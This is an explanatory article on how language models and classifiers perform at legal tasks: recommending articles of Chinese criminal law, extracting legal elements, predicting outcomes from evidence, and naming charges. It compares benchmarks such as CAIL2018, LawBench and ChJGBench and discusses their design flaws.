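| Classifier | Cases | Usual loss | With the top-K term |
|---|---|---|---|
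| CNN (simple neural network) | Chinese | 81.8 | 92.5 |
| RNN (simple neural network) | Chinese | 91.3 | 92.4 |
| CrimeBERT (BERT trained on Chinese criminal cases) | Chinese | 93.4 | 94.1 |
| CNN | European | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| RNN | European | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| LegalBERT (BERT trained on European and US legal text) | European | 88.8 | 92.8 |

For each article on the shortlist, GPT-4o first identifies the article's conditions, looks for matching passages in the facts and decides whether the article fits. This is a loose version of the legal syllogism. Several articles may fit, as when someone breaks into a house and smashes the furniture, and the articles on unlawful intrusion and on damage to property both describe what happened. GPT-4o then chooses the most relevant article, or the one the classifier ranked higher if two seem equally relevant. If none seems relevant, it may choose from the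 whole code.

| System | Chinese cases: accuracy | Chinese cases: macro-F1 | European cases: accuracy | European cases: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 58.0 | 60.2 | 21.6 | 65.7 |
| CrimeBERT or LegalBERT alone | 75.0 | 82.4 | 58.0 | 77.2 |
| Uni-LAP with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.5 | 78.1 | 67.3 | 68.7 |
| Uni-LAP with GPT-4o | 87.6 | 87.3 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

The combination performs much better than either part alone, but this depends on the language model. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the combination has a lower macro-F1 than the classifier alone.

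Chi and colleagues also removed parts of Uni-LAP one at a time. Accuracy on the Chinese cases fell from 87.6 to 59.5 per cent without the final choice among the fitting articles, and to 85.4 per cent without the top-K term. It fell only to 86.2 per cent without the step that checks the facts against each article's conditions, the part of the system that most resembles legal reasoning.

The choice of article can also be debatable. In one European case, officials in Moldova seized a man's car at a checkpoint and made him pay 58 US dollars to get it back, and his complaints to the authorities failed. LegalBERT and GPT-4o, each working alone, predicted the right to a fair trial. Uni-LAP identified both that right and the protection of property as applicable, and selected property as the narrower of the two. This matched the label, though a lawyer might well have pleaded both.

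The main weakness of a classifier is that it can only choose from a fixed list of articles. Chi and colleagues kept only articles that appear more than 1,000 times in their data, which left 73 of the 183 in CAIL2018. Uni-LAP can predict a rare article only if GPT-4o rejects the whole shortlist and names one from memory. To cover a new offence, the classifier would need a new entry on its list and enough decided cases to learn from, and there may be hardly any in the first years after an amendment.

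GPT-4o's errors often came from confusing articles with similar terms, such as those on "toxic and harmful food" and on food that fails safety standards.

### Looking the law up

A model that retrieves articles from an outside source doesn't need retraining when the law changes. Deng, Pei and colleagues used an early version of this approach in *Syllogistic Reasoning for Legal Judgment Analysis*, treating the retrieved articles as the major premise. They had ChatGPT describe the kind of article the facts seemed to call for, then used that description to search a library of articles. ChatGPT judged whether the results covered the facts and, if not, tried again.

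In their example, a man overdraws his credit card by 18,060 yuan and does not repay the bank. ChatGPT's description cites the wrong article, "A324", but it also describes credit card fraud, and the search returns the correct one, Article 196. Retrieval is good at correcting this kind of error, where the model identifies the right offence but gives the wrong article number.

Most such searches compare meanings. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each article and each query into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The search returns the articles whose lists are closest to the query's.

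Simple retrieval often makes little difference. *LegalGraphRAG* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 568 CAIL2018 cases chosen to include many rare offences and several charges per case. The model named the right articles in 35.9 per cent of cases without retrieval and 34.8 per cent with it. Yang, Deng and Dou found much the same with a stronger model, QwQ-32B, on their 1,000 cases. It scored 84.0 per cent on its own and 83.9 per cent with Search-o1, a general method that lets a model search whenever it is unsure.

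Similar cases helped far more. Yang and colleagues gave the models five decided cases resembling the new one, along with the articles and charges the courts had applied. Accuracy rose from 84.0 to 90.4 per cent for QwQ-32B, and from 77.1 to 89.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B, which does less reasoning before it answers.

Their own system, GLARE, adds three things to the model:

1. **More candidates.** The model names the charges it has in mind. The system then adds similar charges from the same chapter of the code and from other chapters, as well as charges that often occur together with them in real cases.
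2. **Cases with reasons.** The system finds five similar cases. For each of them, a language model has already written out why the charge was right and why its closest rivals were wrong.
3. **Searches on open points.** While it reasons, the model searches the web for the difference between two charges or for the threshold that a rule sets, and it can repeat this several times.

GLARE reached 91.3 per cent with QwQ-32B, only about one point more than the five cases alone. Macro-F1 rose more, from 85.4 to 88.5, so the extra parts seem to help mainly with rarer articles.

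*LegalGraphRAG* organises the material before any search. It puts cases, articles and the official interpretations of the articles into separate layers with links between them. Each article also has a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For fraud, the questions are whether the defendant invented facts or hid the truth, whether this misled the victim, and whether the victim gave up property because of that mistake. One copy of the model collects cases and articles, another checks the articles against their checklists and discards those that fail, and a third writes the decision.

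On the 568 hard cases, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on articles from 35.9 to 47.9 per cent, slightly above the 44.9 per cent that the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 reached without retrieval. The system takes about 46 seconds per case, compared with 6 and 11 seconds for two simpler retrieval systems. Its checklists also help the reader by showing which condition the model marked as unmet by the facts.

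### Training a model to search

A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and decides what to look for next. In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), from the Renmin University group that built GLARE, present one for Chinese criminal cases. They looked at failed searches and concluded that the queries usually caused the failures.

Their example is a man who borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. An agent whose first guess is fraud searches for "elements of the crime of fraud" and gets a correct description of fraud, which does not help it choose between fraud and theft. That choice depends on what the owner meant by handing over the phone. A good query therefore mentions the borrowed phone and the escape, and asks whether the victim gave up the property.

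They sort the bad queries into three groups. Some contain only the name of a charge, a general legal term or an article number. Others leave out the facts that would decide between two charges. In the third group, the agent keeps searching around its first guess and ignores results that should have made it revise that guess.

The agent is a version of Qwen3-8B that can search four collections: 491 articles of criminal law, past judgments, 7,214 clauses of judicial interpretations, and 64 sections of sentencing guidelines. It can make up to ten searches per case, and each returns at most four short extracts. Its training has three stages.

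**Rewriting queries.** Yang and colleagues let the untrained agent attempt each training case many times, with settings that vary its attempts. They then pick a search from an attempt and have its query rewritten to make the legal question clearer, add the decisive facts, or redirect the search according to what went wrong in the end. The agent continues from that point with the new results. Attempts that end with the right article, charge and prison term become examples for fine-tuning.

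**Comparing searches on the same case.** The agent's attempts at one case often end differently. If only one of two attempts gets the article and charge right, the difference between their queries is a clue to what a good query contains. If both get the crime right but only one gets the sentence right, the clue concerns the searches on sentencing. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares such pairs and proposes criteria, for example that a query about sentencing should state the charge, the amount of money and any mitigating circumstances. Yang and colleagues keep a criterion only if queries from the better attempt score higher on it in pairs set aside for checking.

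An attempt with a good query may succeed because the agent reasoned better that time, rather than because of the query. The rewritten queries reduce this problem because more than half of the 20,844 pairs share everything up to the changed query. This makes the query a more likely cause of what follows, although chance still affects the rest of the attempt.

**Rewarding good queries.** The agent then practises by reinforcement learning, in which it makes several attempts at a case and training strengthens whatever earned the higher reward. The reward has three parts: correct final answers, correct format, and the quality of the queries. The larger model marks each query on every relevant criterion with 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. For an attempt with *m* searches, the reward for queries is

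R(queries) = (1/m) × Σ [ weight of the criterion × mark ]

where Σ adds up over all searches and criteria, and the weights for one search add up to 1. The agent can thus earn something for a well-aimed search even if its final answer is wrong. After each round, Yang and colleagues collect new attempts from the improved agent and revise the criteria, and they stop when a round no longer brings a clear improvement.

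They tested the result on 1,000 cases from CAIL2018, sampled evenly across charges so that rare crimes count as much as common ones.

| System | Article accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 60.9 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with the four search tools | 62.9 | 44.8 |
| GLARE, using Qwen3-8B | 76.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen-Max (large general model), no search | 78.8 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on successful searches | 79.9 | 70.0 |
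| BERT, no search | 80.6 | 68.3 |
| The fine-tuned model, after practice rewarded for final answers only | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| LegalEvolver | 82.1 | 70.7 |

LegalEvolver ranks first on articles, charges and prison terms. Its lead over BERT on articles is 15 cases in 1,000, though, a difference that could be due to the choice of cases. Its lead is firmer on 2,000 cases with several defendants each from the CMDL dataset, where it scored 85.7 per cent against 81.6 for BERT and 82.0 for Qwen-Max.

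Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, which added 17 points to the untrained agent's 62.9 per cent. Practice with rewards added about two more, including 1.4 from comparing queries. The fine-tuning examples come from the same kind of decided cases that BERT learns from, so the model may simply have learned which facts go with which article. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of removing several parts of the training, but they did not test the trained model without its search tools, so it is unknown how much of the 82.1 per cent comes from searching.

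The agent's collection of past judgments comes from China Judgments Online, which is also the source of CAIL2018. The test is fair only if the agent's collection leaves out the test cases.

### Why access to the law adds so little

The four search tools gave the untrained agent access to every article of the criminal code but raised its accuracy by only two points. This is partly because a model bases its searches on its initial classification of the case. If it mistakes the phone case for fraud, it looks up the article on fraud, and nothing there shows that the charge should be theft.

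Another difficulty is that a search by meaning returns articles that resemble each other, which the model then has to tell apart. Chen and colleagues measured this by giving a model the correct articles for each case and similar ones that did not apply.

| Material given to the model | Article accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the correct articles | 74.7 |
| With 2 similar articles | 57.2 |
| With 4 similar articles | 51.1 |
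| With 6 similar articles | 46.8 |

In the first row, the model could have scored 100 per cent by copying the numbers it was given, but it got a quarter of the cases wrong. Even with the right text, it did not always identify that text as applicable. Adding six plausible distractors lowered its score by another 28 points, and any real search returns distractors.

The wording of an article also leaves out much of what decides a case. Judicial interpretations and past decisions often determine how large a sum must be to count as "relatively large", or where theft ends and fraud begins. This fits the finding that five similar cases helped QwQ-32B much more than searching the web did. A decided case shows the facts together with the article applied to them. It also offers a ready answer, since the model can simply repeat the article if all five cases cite it.

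BERT learns only from the facts of old cases and the article numbers attached to them, not from the text of the code. It still scores nearly 20 points higher than Qwen3-8B does when given the whole code, so a system can score well on article recommendation without being trained on or given the text of the articles.

Stronger general models may need less help. DeepSeek-R1, without search or further training, scored 87.2 per cent in the *GLARE* test, above BERT's 85.8. LegalEvolver starts from a small model and was not compared with any of the leading models of late 2026.

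### One wrong article in five

A model that is 82 per cent accurate picks the wrong article in nearly one case in five. The error rate depends heavily on the cases, as a comparison of the four tests shows.

| Test | Cases | BERT-type classifier | Large general model, no search | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GLARE* | 1,000, balanced by charge | 85.8 | 87.2 (DeepSeek-R1) | 91.3 |
| Uni-LAP | 29,388, common articles only | 75.0 | 58.0 (GPT-4o) | 87.6 |
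| *LegalEvolver* | 1,000, balanced by charge | 80.6 | 78.8 (Qwen-Max) | 82.1 |
| *LegalGraphRAG* | 568, chosen to be hard | not tested | 44.9 (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 47.9 |

All four take their cases from CAIL2018, and their best scores range from 47.9 to 91.3 per cent. GLARE scored 91.3 in its own test and 76.9 in the newer one, where it ran on a much smaller model and BERT also did worse. A buyer of legal software can learn very little from a percentage without a description of the cases.

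Theft accounts for about five cases in 1,000 in a balanced test, but it is one of the most common crimes in real courts. A system would therefore probably make fewer mistakes in everyday work than these tests suggest. However, lawyers hardly need help finding the article on theft. Help is most useful with unfamiliar offences or articles that look alike, and the errors are concentrated there. LegalEvolver's macro-F1 of 70.7, compared with an accuracy of 82.1, also suggests this pattern.

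A wrong article also looks like a right one. It is a real provision, usually on a related subject, and the model may explain convincingly why it applies. Confirming that the article exists would not reveal the mistake, so the user has to check it against the facts and know which other articles to compare it with.

For this reason a shortlist may serve a lawyer better than a single answer. The Uni-LAP classifier's top three suggestions contained 94.1 per cent of the applicable articles, although only among the 73 common ones. A lawyer can read three articles in a few minutes, and comparing them shows which distinction decides the case.

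A system is also more likely to miss an article when a case needs more of them. A complete judgment on Zhu would cite up to five. If a system found each one 82 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would find all five in about 37 per cent of such cases. The real figure could be higher or lower, and tests based on CAIL2018 cannot measure it because that dataset leaves out four of the five articles.

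## Recognising the legal elements in the facts

Once a system has found the right article, it still has to show that the facts meet the article's conditions. It has to go through a story full of names, times and places, pick out the facts that have legal consequences, and decide what each one counts as in law.

### Five elements in one passage

Suppose a court file contains this passage:

> In March the cashier of a public school moved 60,000 yuan from the school's account to his own and bought shares with it. He made no entry in the books. In July auditors found the money missing.

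When an official takes public money, at least two crimes in the Chinese code could fit. Taking it for good is embezzlement, and using it for a while with the intention of giving it back is misappropriation of public funds.

| Element | What the passage offers | What the reader still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Status | He is the cashier of a public school | Whether that makes him a state functionary (other articles apply if it does not) |
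| Act | He moved the money to his own account | Whether he used the powers of his job to do it |
| Amount | 60,000 yuan | Whether this reaches the threshold for the crime in question |
| Result | The money was gone from March to July | Whether the school lost the money or only the use of it |
| Intent | Nothing | Whether he meant to keep the money or put it back |

The choice between the two crimes depends on the cashier's intent, which the passage does not mention. A court would infer it from the other facts. The missing entry in the books suggests that the cashier never meant to return the money, while buying shares is consistent with either intention.

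A reader also has to know the rule to tell which facts matter. The purchase of shares is relevant to misappropriation because the code is stricter when an official uses the money to make a profit, but it does not matter which shares he bought.

Chinese criminal lawyers commonly sort the elements of a crime into four groups: the interest that the crime harms, the act and its results, the offender, and the offender's state of mind. *JUREX-4E* (2025) contains legal experts' descriptions of these elements for 155 frequently charged crimes, averaging 472.5 words per crime. The descriptions set out what the rules require, so a model can compare the facts of a case with them. Adding them to a system that searches for similar cases improved its results, which suggests that a written list of elements helps a model identify the relevant details.

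### A thousand passages from labour disputes

The element task from Dai and colleagues has 1,000 short passages from labour disputes. The model reads each passage and picks one of 20 labels, which come with brief descriptions. In their example, a third party had brought a group of workers together for a construction job, and a man named Wu later gave them promissory notes for 140,070 yuan in unpaid wages. The correct label is "non-payment of full labor remuneration".

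| Model | Kind | Weighted F1 | Matthews correlation | Miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 82.3 | 0.80 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | General | 79.3 | 0.77 | 0.1 |
| Ziya-LLaMA | General, base model of ChatLaw | 58.4 | 0.54 | 0 |
| ChatGLM-6B | General, base model of Fuzi-Mingcha | 49.8 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| ChatLaw | Legal | 31.3 | 0.24 | 28.8 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha | Legal | 12.6 | 0.09 | 7.5 |
| Lawyer-LLaMA | Legal | 1.5 | 0.02 | 97.0 |

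The two OpenAI models, both from 2023, score far higher than the others, and their high correlations show that they were using the passages. They also beat a supervised classifier that other researchers trained for element recognition, which scored 71.0 under its own test conditions. ChatLaw, the best of the seven legal models, scores little more than half as much as its base model.

Much of the legal models' failure again came from the form of their answers. When the question included worked examples, Lawyer-LLaMA's accuracy rose from 0.8 to 55.9 per cent and ChatLaw's from 30.5 to 58.1. Their base models reached 50.7 and 56.9 per cent with the same examples, so the legal training had added a few points at most. Baichuan2-Chat, a general model of similar size, did better than all of them, with 72.7 per cent.

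Labelling sentences is useful for tasks such as sorting a long file, but it covers only part of the minor premise. The passage about Wu contains the words "unpaid wages", and the right label nearly paraphrases them. A court would have more trouble deciding who owed the wages, since one person recruited the workers and another signed the notes. A defendant in Wu's position would probably contest the "existence of labor relations", which is also on the list of labels, but the test accepts only one label per passage.

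The task also doesn't test whether a model can notice that a condition is missing. A lawyer checks the conditions of a rule one by one and stops if the facts fail to meet one. Here the model labels a sentence without being given a rule. Some of the labels, such as "payment of economic compensation", describe a remedy rather than a condition. The rarest label applies to only two of the 1,000 passages, so a model could miss it every time with almost no loss in weighted F1.

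Dai and colleagues test the simpler task of copying out details with a separate set of 1,040 questions on criminal cases. The model has to name the suspect, the victim, the time, the stolen goods or their value. In one passage, a set of batteries worth 1,488 yuan is stolen, and the model has to give that sum. GPT-4 got 80.7 per cent right, ChatGPT 61.7 and the best legal model, again ChatLaw, 52.2. In some of the errors, the model may only have copied too many or too few words. Still, the value of the goods can decide whether a theft is a crime and which range of punishment applies, so a lawyer would have to check every figure.

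For complete criminal judgments, Hu and colleagues score two yes-or-no findings about each defendant: whether he is a recidivist, and whether there is any mitigating circumstance, such as voluntary surrender, confession or compensation for the victim. For Zhu, the lookout, answering "yes" on mitigation would earn full marks whichever paragraph of Article 67 applied to him.

### Extracting elements from criminal cases

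Liang, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction*, use a language model to find the words in criminal cases that bear on the elements. They start from the worry that classifiers learn clues with no legal meaning, and they cite earlier work in which changes to the punctuation of a case description altered the predicted result. Their system works in four steps:

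1. A keyword program scores the words in the case descriptions by frequency, position and context, and the system samples 150 candidates.
2. A language model checks each candidate with the help of a legal word list. In the prompt that they print, the crimes are intentional injury and intentional homicide. The model works out what a word means in criminal law, relates it to elements such as intent, harmful act and harmful result, and drops names, places and dates.
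3. The system merges words with similar meanings, such as "steal" and "pilfer", into one factor.
4. It estimates from past cases how strongly each factor affects each charge, and trains a small classifier to pay more attention to the words behind the strong ones.

On five groups of similar charges from CAIL2018, the full system named the right charge in 89.3 per cent of cases, compared with 87.3 per cent for a version without the language model's check. The check added 1.2 points in the group on personal injury and 2.9 points in the group on abuse of power and dereliction of duty.

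That is some evidence that the language model separates relevant words from noise. However, plain BERT, which uses no factors, reached 88.5 per cent on the same cases. The extracted factors therefore lowered the score without the check and raised it by less than one point with the check. Qwen3-14B, a general model with no training on the task, scored 68.0 per cent.

Liang and colleagues evaluate only the final charge and never compare the factors with a lawyer's list. A word can help to predict a charge without being evidence of any element. The filter may also remove relevant facts. A rule that discards dates would remove March and July from the cashier's case. These dates could matter because misappropriation can depend on whether the money went unreturned for more than three months. The prompt also requires at least 15 terms, even if fewer are relevant.

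*GLIER* (2026), a system for finding similar cases, used language models, mainly ChatGLM, to list the charge and the legal elements of each case. Two law graduate students checked the results for 100 cases. The charge was right in 97.0 per cent of them, but only 82.0 per cent of the listed elements were correct. The students' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.71.

The model was better at naming the result than at listing the facts that should support it. One likely reason is that judgments usually name the charge outright, while the elements are scattered through the text. The 82.0 per cent is a precision score, so it does not penalise the model for elements it left out.

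*An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) defines a task closer to what a criminal lawyer does. The model reads a description of a crime and selects the elements of the offence from a list of 129. Because the listed elements all come from articles of the law, the model's answer could serve directly as a minor premise.

### Telling a finding from an allegation

Before a fact can count as an element, the reader needs to know who is asserting it. A judgment repeats what the prosecution alleged, what witnesses said and what the defence conceded, and the court accepts only some of this.

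For *HKJudge*, Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten graduate students of legal linguistics label about 290,000 sentences from 4,000 Hong Kong criminal judgments. Each sentence received one of 26 roles, 15 of which are kinds of factual statement, such as a charge, an event, a previous record, an admission or a mere assertion. Agreement between the students, corrected for chance, was 0.8. They had the most trouble with admissions and assertions. In one sentence a lawyer "accepted" that the defendant had caused a loss, which could be a concession on the defendant's behalf or just counsel's phrasing.

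Without any training on the task, Claude Opus 4 gave the right role to 77.2 per cent of sentences and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.8. Gemini had the highest macro-F1, 72.4, compared with 62.2 for the best of the BERT-type classifiers, which were trained on the data. Xuan and colleagues conclude that all models fall noticeably short of the experts. The gap may be modest, though, because students had to reach only 80 per cent accuracy on a trial set before the project accepted their labels.

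Their other task is called "legal element extraction", but the elements are the charge, prison term and fine in the court's ruling, which belong to the conclusion of the syllogism.

### Looking for factors inside the model

American research on law and AI has long used factors, which are typical patterns of facts that favour one side. A rule cannot apply if one of its elements is missing, but a missing factor only weakens a party's case. The best-known list, from the CATO program, has 26 factors for trade secret disputes, such as the defendant having signed a nondisclosure agreement or the plaintiff having taken no security measures.

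Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for these 26 factors in the internal states of three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B. These states are long lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads. They trained simple classifiers to tell from those numbers alone whether a passage expressed a given factor. Language models had written and labelled the passages, each two to four sentences long, and a human check confirmed 217 of 220 labels.

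The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a passage with the factor higher than a passage without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For every factor in every model, the best classifier had an AUC of at least 0.998.

Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that a program counting only words and pairs of words was also nearly perfect. The wording revealed the factor, so the test cannot show whether the models had grasped the legal idea or just the vocabulary.

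When each internal state was broken down into thousands of separate features, the single feature that best signalled each factor reached an average AUC of about 0.95, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for five features chosen at random.

The inventory of these features also shows some confusion between factors. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature is the best signal both that the product could be reverse-engineered and that the defendant actually did reverse-engineer it. A defendant who copied stolen plans can prove the first but not the second. The other two models have separate features for this pair, but each uses one feature both for information that was available from public sources and for information that the plaintiff disclosed in a public forum.

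### Facts written after the verdict

The facts in most of these tests come from published judgments. A judge writes that part of a judgment after the court has heard the evidence, chosen between conflicting accounts and reached a result. The text leaves out what turned out not to matter, and it may already use the terms of the rule the court will apply.

The cashier's case shows how much this could help a model. A judge who had settled on embezzlement might write that the cashier "concealed the transfer and took the money", while one who had settled on misappropriation might write that he "used school funds to trade shares". Either wording makes the element of intent, which the original passage left open, almost explicit.

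Zhu's case is a real example of a fact that someone had classified before the model read it. The description in the test from Dai and colleagues says that he "truthfully confessed", which echoes the condition in Article 67.

Newer benchmarks still work this way. *UA-Legal-Bench* (2026), a set of tests on Ukrainian law, has models predict one of six outcomes from the facts section of a decision with the ruling hidden. The model can't see the ruling, but it still reads an account of the facts that the court wrote to go with it. Hu and colleagues also give the model the court's own findings of fact.

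*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) relates an objection that Medvedeva and McBride raised in 2023 to research on predicting judgments. They argued that litigants and their lawyers learn the established facts only very late in a case, so a forecast that depends on those facts comes too late to help anyone decide whether to sue or settle. On this view, a high score on a test that supplies those facts is weak evidence of an ability to forecast judgments.

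### Starting from the evidence

Liu and colleagues tested how well a model could predict a court's decisions without the court's findings of fact. They collected 657 Chinese civil cases of ten kinds, with the plaintiff's claims, the evidence each side submitted, the facts the court found and its decision on each claim. The model had to predict whether the court supported a claim fully, supported it in part or rejected it.

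One case concerns a restaurant's lease. The landlord demanded about 142,000 yuan and said the tenant was still there on 7 July 2023. The tenant offered a closure application and a chat record to show that the restaurant had moved out on 31 May. The court used the same chat record to find that the tenant had not left before 7 July, and awarded the landlord 35,752 yuan, including rent for June. A model given only the court's findings does not have to weigh the chat record.

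Each model made its predictions from the evidence alone, from the evidence plus facts it had inferred, and from the facts found by the court.

| Model | Kind | Evidence alone | With inferred facts | With the court's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 50.8 | 52.6 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | General | 50.7 | 51.5 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | General | 45.1 | 48.1 | 49.5 |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | General | 40.3 | 40.5 | 40.2 |
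| LawJustice-Llama3.1-8B | Legal | 35.2 | 29.0 | 32.3 |
| Law-Llama3.1-8B | Legal | 31.1 | 30.1 | 33.1 |

The figures are percentages of claims predicted correctly. Both legal models did worse than answering "fully supported" every time, which would give 38.7.

The two strongest models scored five or six points higher when given the court's facts. Liu and colleagues report that inferring the facts first closed 38.5 per cent of the gap on average, but the average covers only the four general models. In cases where both sides had submitted evidence, GPT-4o did slightly worse with its inferred facts (49.4 per cent) than with the evidence alone (50.9 per cent).

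The models also tended to side with the plaintiff. Working from inferred facts, Claude predicted 84.8 per cent of claims correctly in cases that the plaintiff won outright and 42.8 per cent in cases that the plaintiff lost. This may be partly because plaintiffs submitted more evidence, an average of 4.26 pieces against the defendants' 1.83.

The court's findings probably add more than five or six points, because Liu and colleagues also took the evidence lists from the judgments. A judge had therefore already selected and summarised the evidence, and their legal experts removed cases in which the court had described it too vaguely. A lawyer preparing a case has to work from unsorted contracts and messages, some of them useless.

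Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022), in *ClassActionPrediction*, avoid this problem for American class actions by using the plaintiffs' claims, which are written before any decision and so are free of hindsight. The model the researchers trained was right in 63 per cent of cases, while human experts were right in 53 per cent. However, the claims give only the plaintiffs' account of the facts.

### When the facts are already settled

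Some uses do not require a forecast because the facts are already settled. Liu and colleagues divide a trial into two tasks, finding the facts and applying the law to them. A judge who has found the facts can use a prediction as a reference when applying the law, to help decide similar cases consistently. Lawyers can do the same when their clients agree on what happened, or when an appeal concerns only a point of law. The court's findings are the natural input for these uses, and a test that uses such findings is fair for them.

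This answers the objection for those users, but it doesn't make the models accurate. Even with the court's facts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 44 per cent of the claims wrong. It got 64.5 per cent right where the defendant had submitted no evidence and 51.2 per cent right where both sides had submitted some, so disputed cases stayed harder even after the court had settled the facts.

The wording of the findings also remains a problem. A judge who asks for help before drafting the judgment will probably type in rough notes, but the models have mostly done well on finished prose. If the notes on the cashier record only that the money was missing in July, the model has to supply the intent or point out that nobody has established it.

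## Naming the charge

In the Chinese criminal code, the right article usually identifies the charge. Article 264 covers theft and Article 266 covers fraud, for example, but some articles contain several offences. Naming the charge is hard when two neighbouring offences share most of their conditions.

A supervised classifier picks the most probable charge from a fixed list. TopJudge, a classifier from 2018, follows the order in which a judge decides, so it predicts the article first and uses that prediction to help predict the charge. A language model writes the name of the charge, with or without reasons, so it can name a charge that does not exist in the code.

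### The borrowed phone

The phone case from Yang and colleagues shows how similar two offences can be. A man asks a woman to lend him her phone and runs off with it. It looks like fraud because he uses a trick and she hands the phone over.

Fraud requires the victim to give up the property because of the trick. This woman handed the man the phone only so he could make a call while she stood next to him. She never meant to part with it, so he took it without her consent, which is theft. If he had offered to buy it and shown her a faked payment, she would have meant to hand it over for good, and the offence would be fraud. The two stories share nearly all their words, and both involve a stranger, a phone, a lie and an escape.

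The case is harder if the man borrows the phone for a weekend and the woman goes home without it. She has given up control for two days but still expects the phone back. A court would have to decide whether that is enough for fraud, and when the man decided to keep the phone. If he tore it out of her hand, a lawyer would also consider forcible seizure, a separate offence under Article 267.

The choice of charge can decide whether there is a crime. China's highest court and national prosecutor's office set the minimum value for theft at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan in a 2013 interpretation, and let each province choose a figure in that range. Their 2011 interpretation on fraud set a range of 3,000 to 10,000 yuan. A phone worth 2,500 yuan therefore meets the minimum for theft in some provinces but falls below the minimum for ordinary fraud in all of them.

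### Four tests, four levels of difficulty

General models have scored anywhere from 35 to 100 on charge prediction, depending largely on the test.

| Test | What the model does | General models | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAiW | Chooses among three charges | GPT-4 (November 2023) | 100 (weighted F1) |
| ChJGBench | Writes the reasoning and ruling, with no list of charges | Seven, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 96.0 to 97.7 (F1 per defendant) |
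| CAIL2018, 1,000 cases balanced by charge | Names the charge from the facts | Qwen-Max | 76.4 (accuracy), 67.9 (macro-F1) |
| CAIL2018, same cases | Names the charge from the facts | Qwen3-8B | 56.9 (accuracy), 34.6 (macro-F1) |
| LawBench | Names the charge | Six, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.0 to 63.7 (F1) |

Differences between the models explain little of this spread. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on both ChJGBench and LawBench in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*.

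| Model | Charges, ChJGBench | Charges, LawBench | Articles, LawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.1 | 63.7 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.7 | 60.7 | 86.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.9 | 60.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.5 | 56.1 | 72.1 |
| Grok-4 | 97.6 | 55.3 | 84.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.0 | 55.0 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.0 | 53.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 95.7 | 35.2 | 30.6 |

All eight models lose at least 33 points between the two tests, so the tests must differ in the answers they require or in how those answers are scored.

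The number of charges to choose from may affect scores. *LAiW* offers three, so a model guessing at random would be right a third of the time. The balanced CAIL2018 cases and a companion set with several defendants per case together cover 201 charges. But a long list cannot fully explain low scores, because the models score about 97 on ChJGBench, which has no list.

The input in ChJGBench includes a background part, which Hu and colleagues define as a summary of the claims, defences or charges that the parties raised at the start. In a criminal case this probably includes the prosecution's charge, and a model that repeats it is right whenever the court convicted as charged. This would explain why Qwen3-8B, a small model, scores within two points of the best model.

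A model still has to use what it reads, and Llama-3.1-8B, which is about as small, scored only 22.1 on the same task. For most models, however, the score seems to depend very little on legal skill. Eight of the nine models tested by Hu and colleagues scored between 96.0 and 97.7, and the ninth, a legal model called WisdomInterrogatory, scored 46.8. Hu and colleagues suggest that the charge score may help identify models that are good at legal classification because it varies widely between models, but nearly all of that variation comes from WisdomInterrogatory. Cases in which the court convicted the defendant of a different offence from the one alleged would be a better test.

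A charge can also end up in the facts by accident. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (Hou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10 per cent of the documents in a large collection of cases contain errors in the standard phrases that separate one part from the next. A program that relies on those phrases to extract the facts may include some of the court's reasoning, which usually names the crime.

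**Rare charges.** On the original CAIL2018 cases, where a few common charges dominate, a simple neural network reached 97.6 per cent accuracy while missing most of the rare ones. BERT, a stronger classifier, reached 76.4 per cent on the 1,000 balanced cases. The experiments differ in more than sampling, but one would expect a drop of this size when rare offences count as much as theft.

Qwen3-8B's macro-F1 is 22 points lower than its accuracy, which is odd because the test has about the same number of cases for each charge, so accuracy is roughly the average recall. One likely explanation is that the model writes names that are not on the official list, such as "phone theft". If the scoring program treats each of these as an extra charge with an F1 of 0, macro-F1 falls sharply. Search-o1, a general search method, raised the same model's macro-F1 from 34.6 to 59.0 but its accuracy only from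 56.9 to 67.7. That would fit this explanation if the search results gave the model the official names.

**Several defendants.** Yang and colleagues also tested models on 2,000 cases from the CMDL dataset, which have an average of 2.95 defendants and descriptions nearly three times as long as the single-defendant cases. All six general models without search did better on these cases, even though they had to work out who did what. Qwen-Max rose from 76.4 to 83.3 per cent and Qwen3-8B from 56.9 to 73.6. Co-defendants often commit the same crime, so a model that recognises the offence once may get several answers right. The two sets also contain different mixes of charges, so the comparison does not show that extra defendants make a case easier, but it does rule them out as a general reason for low scores.

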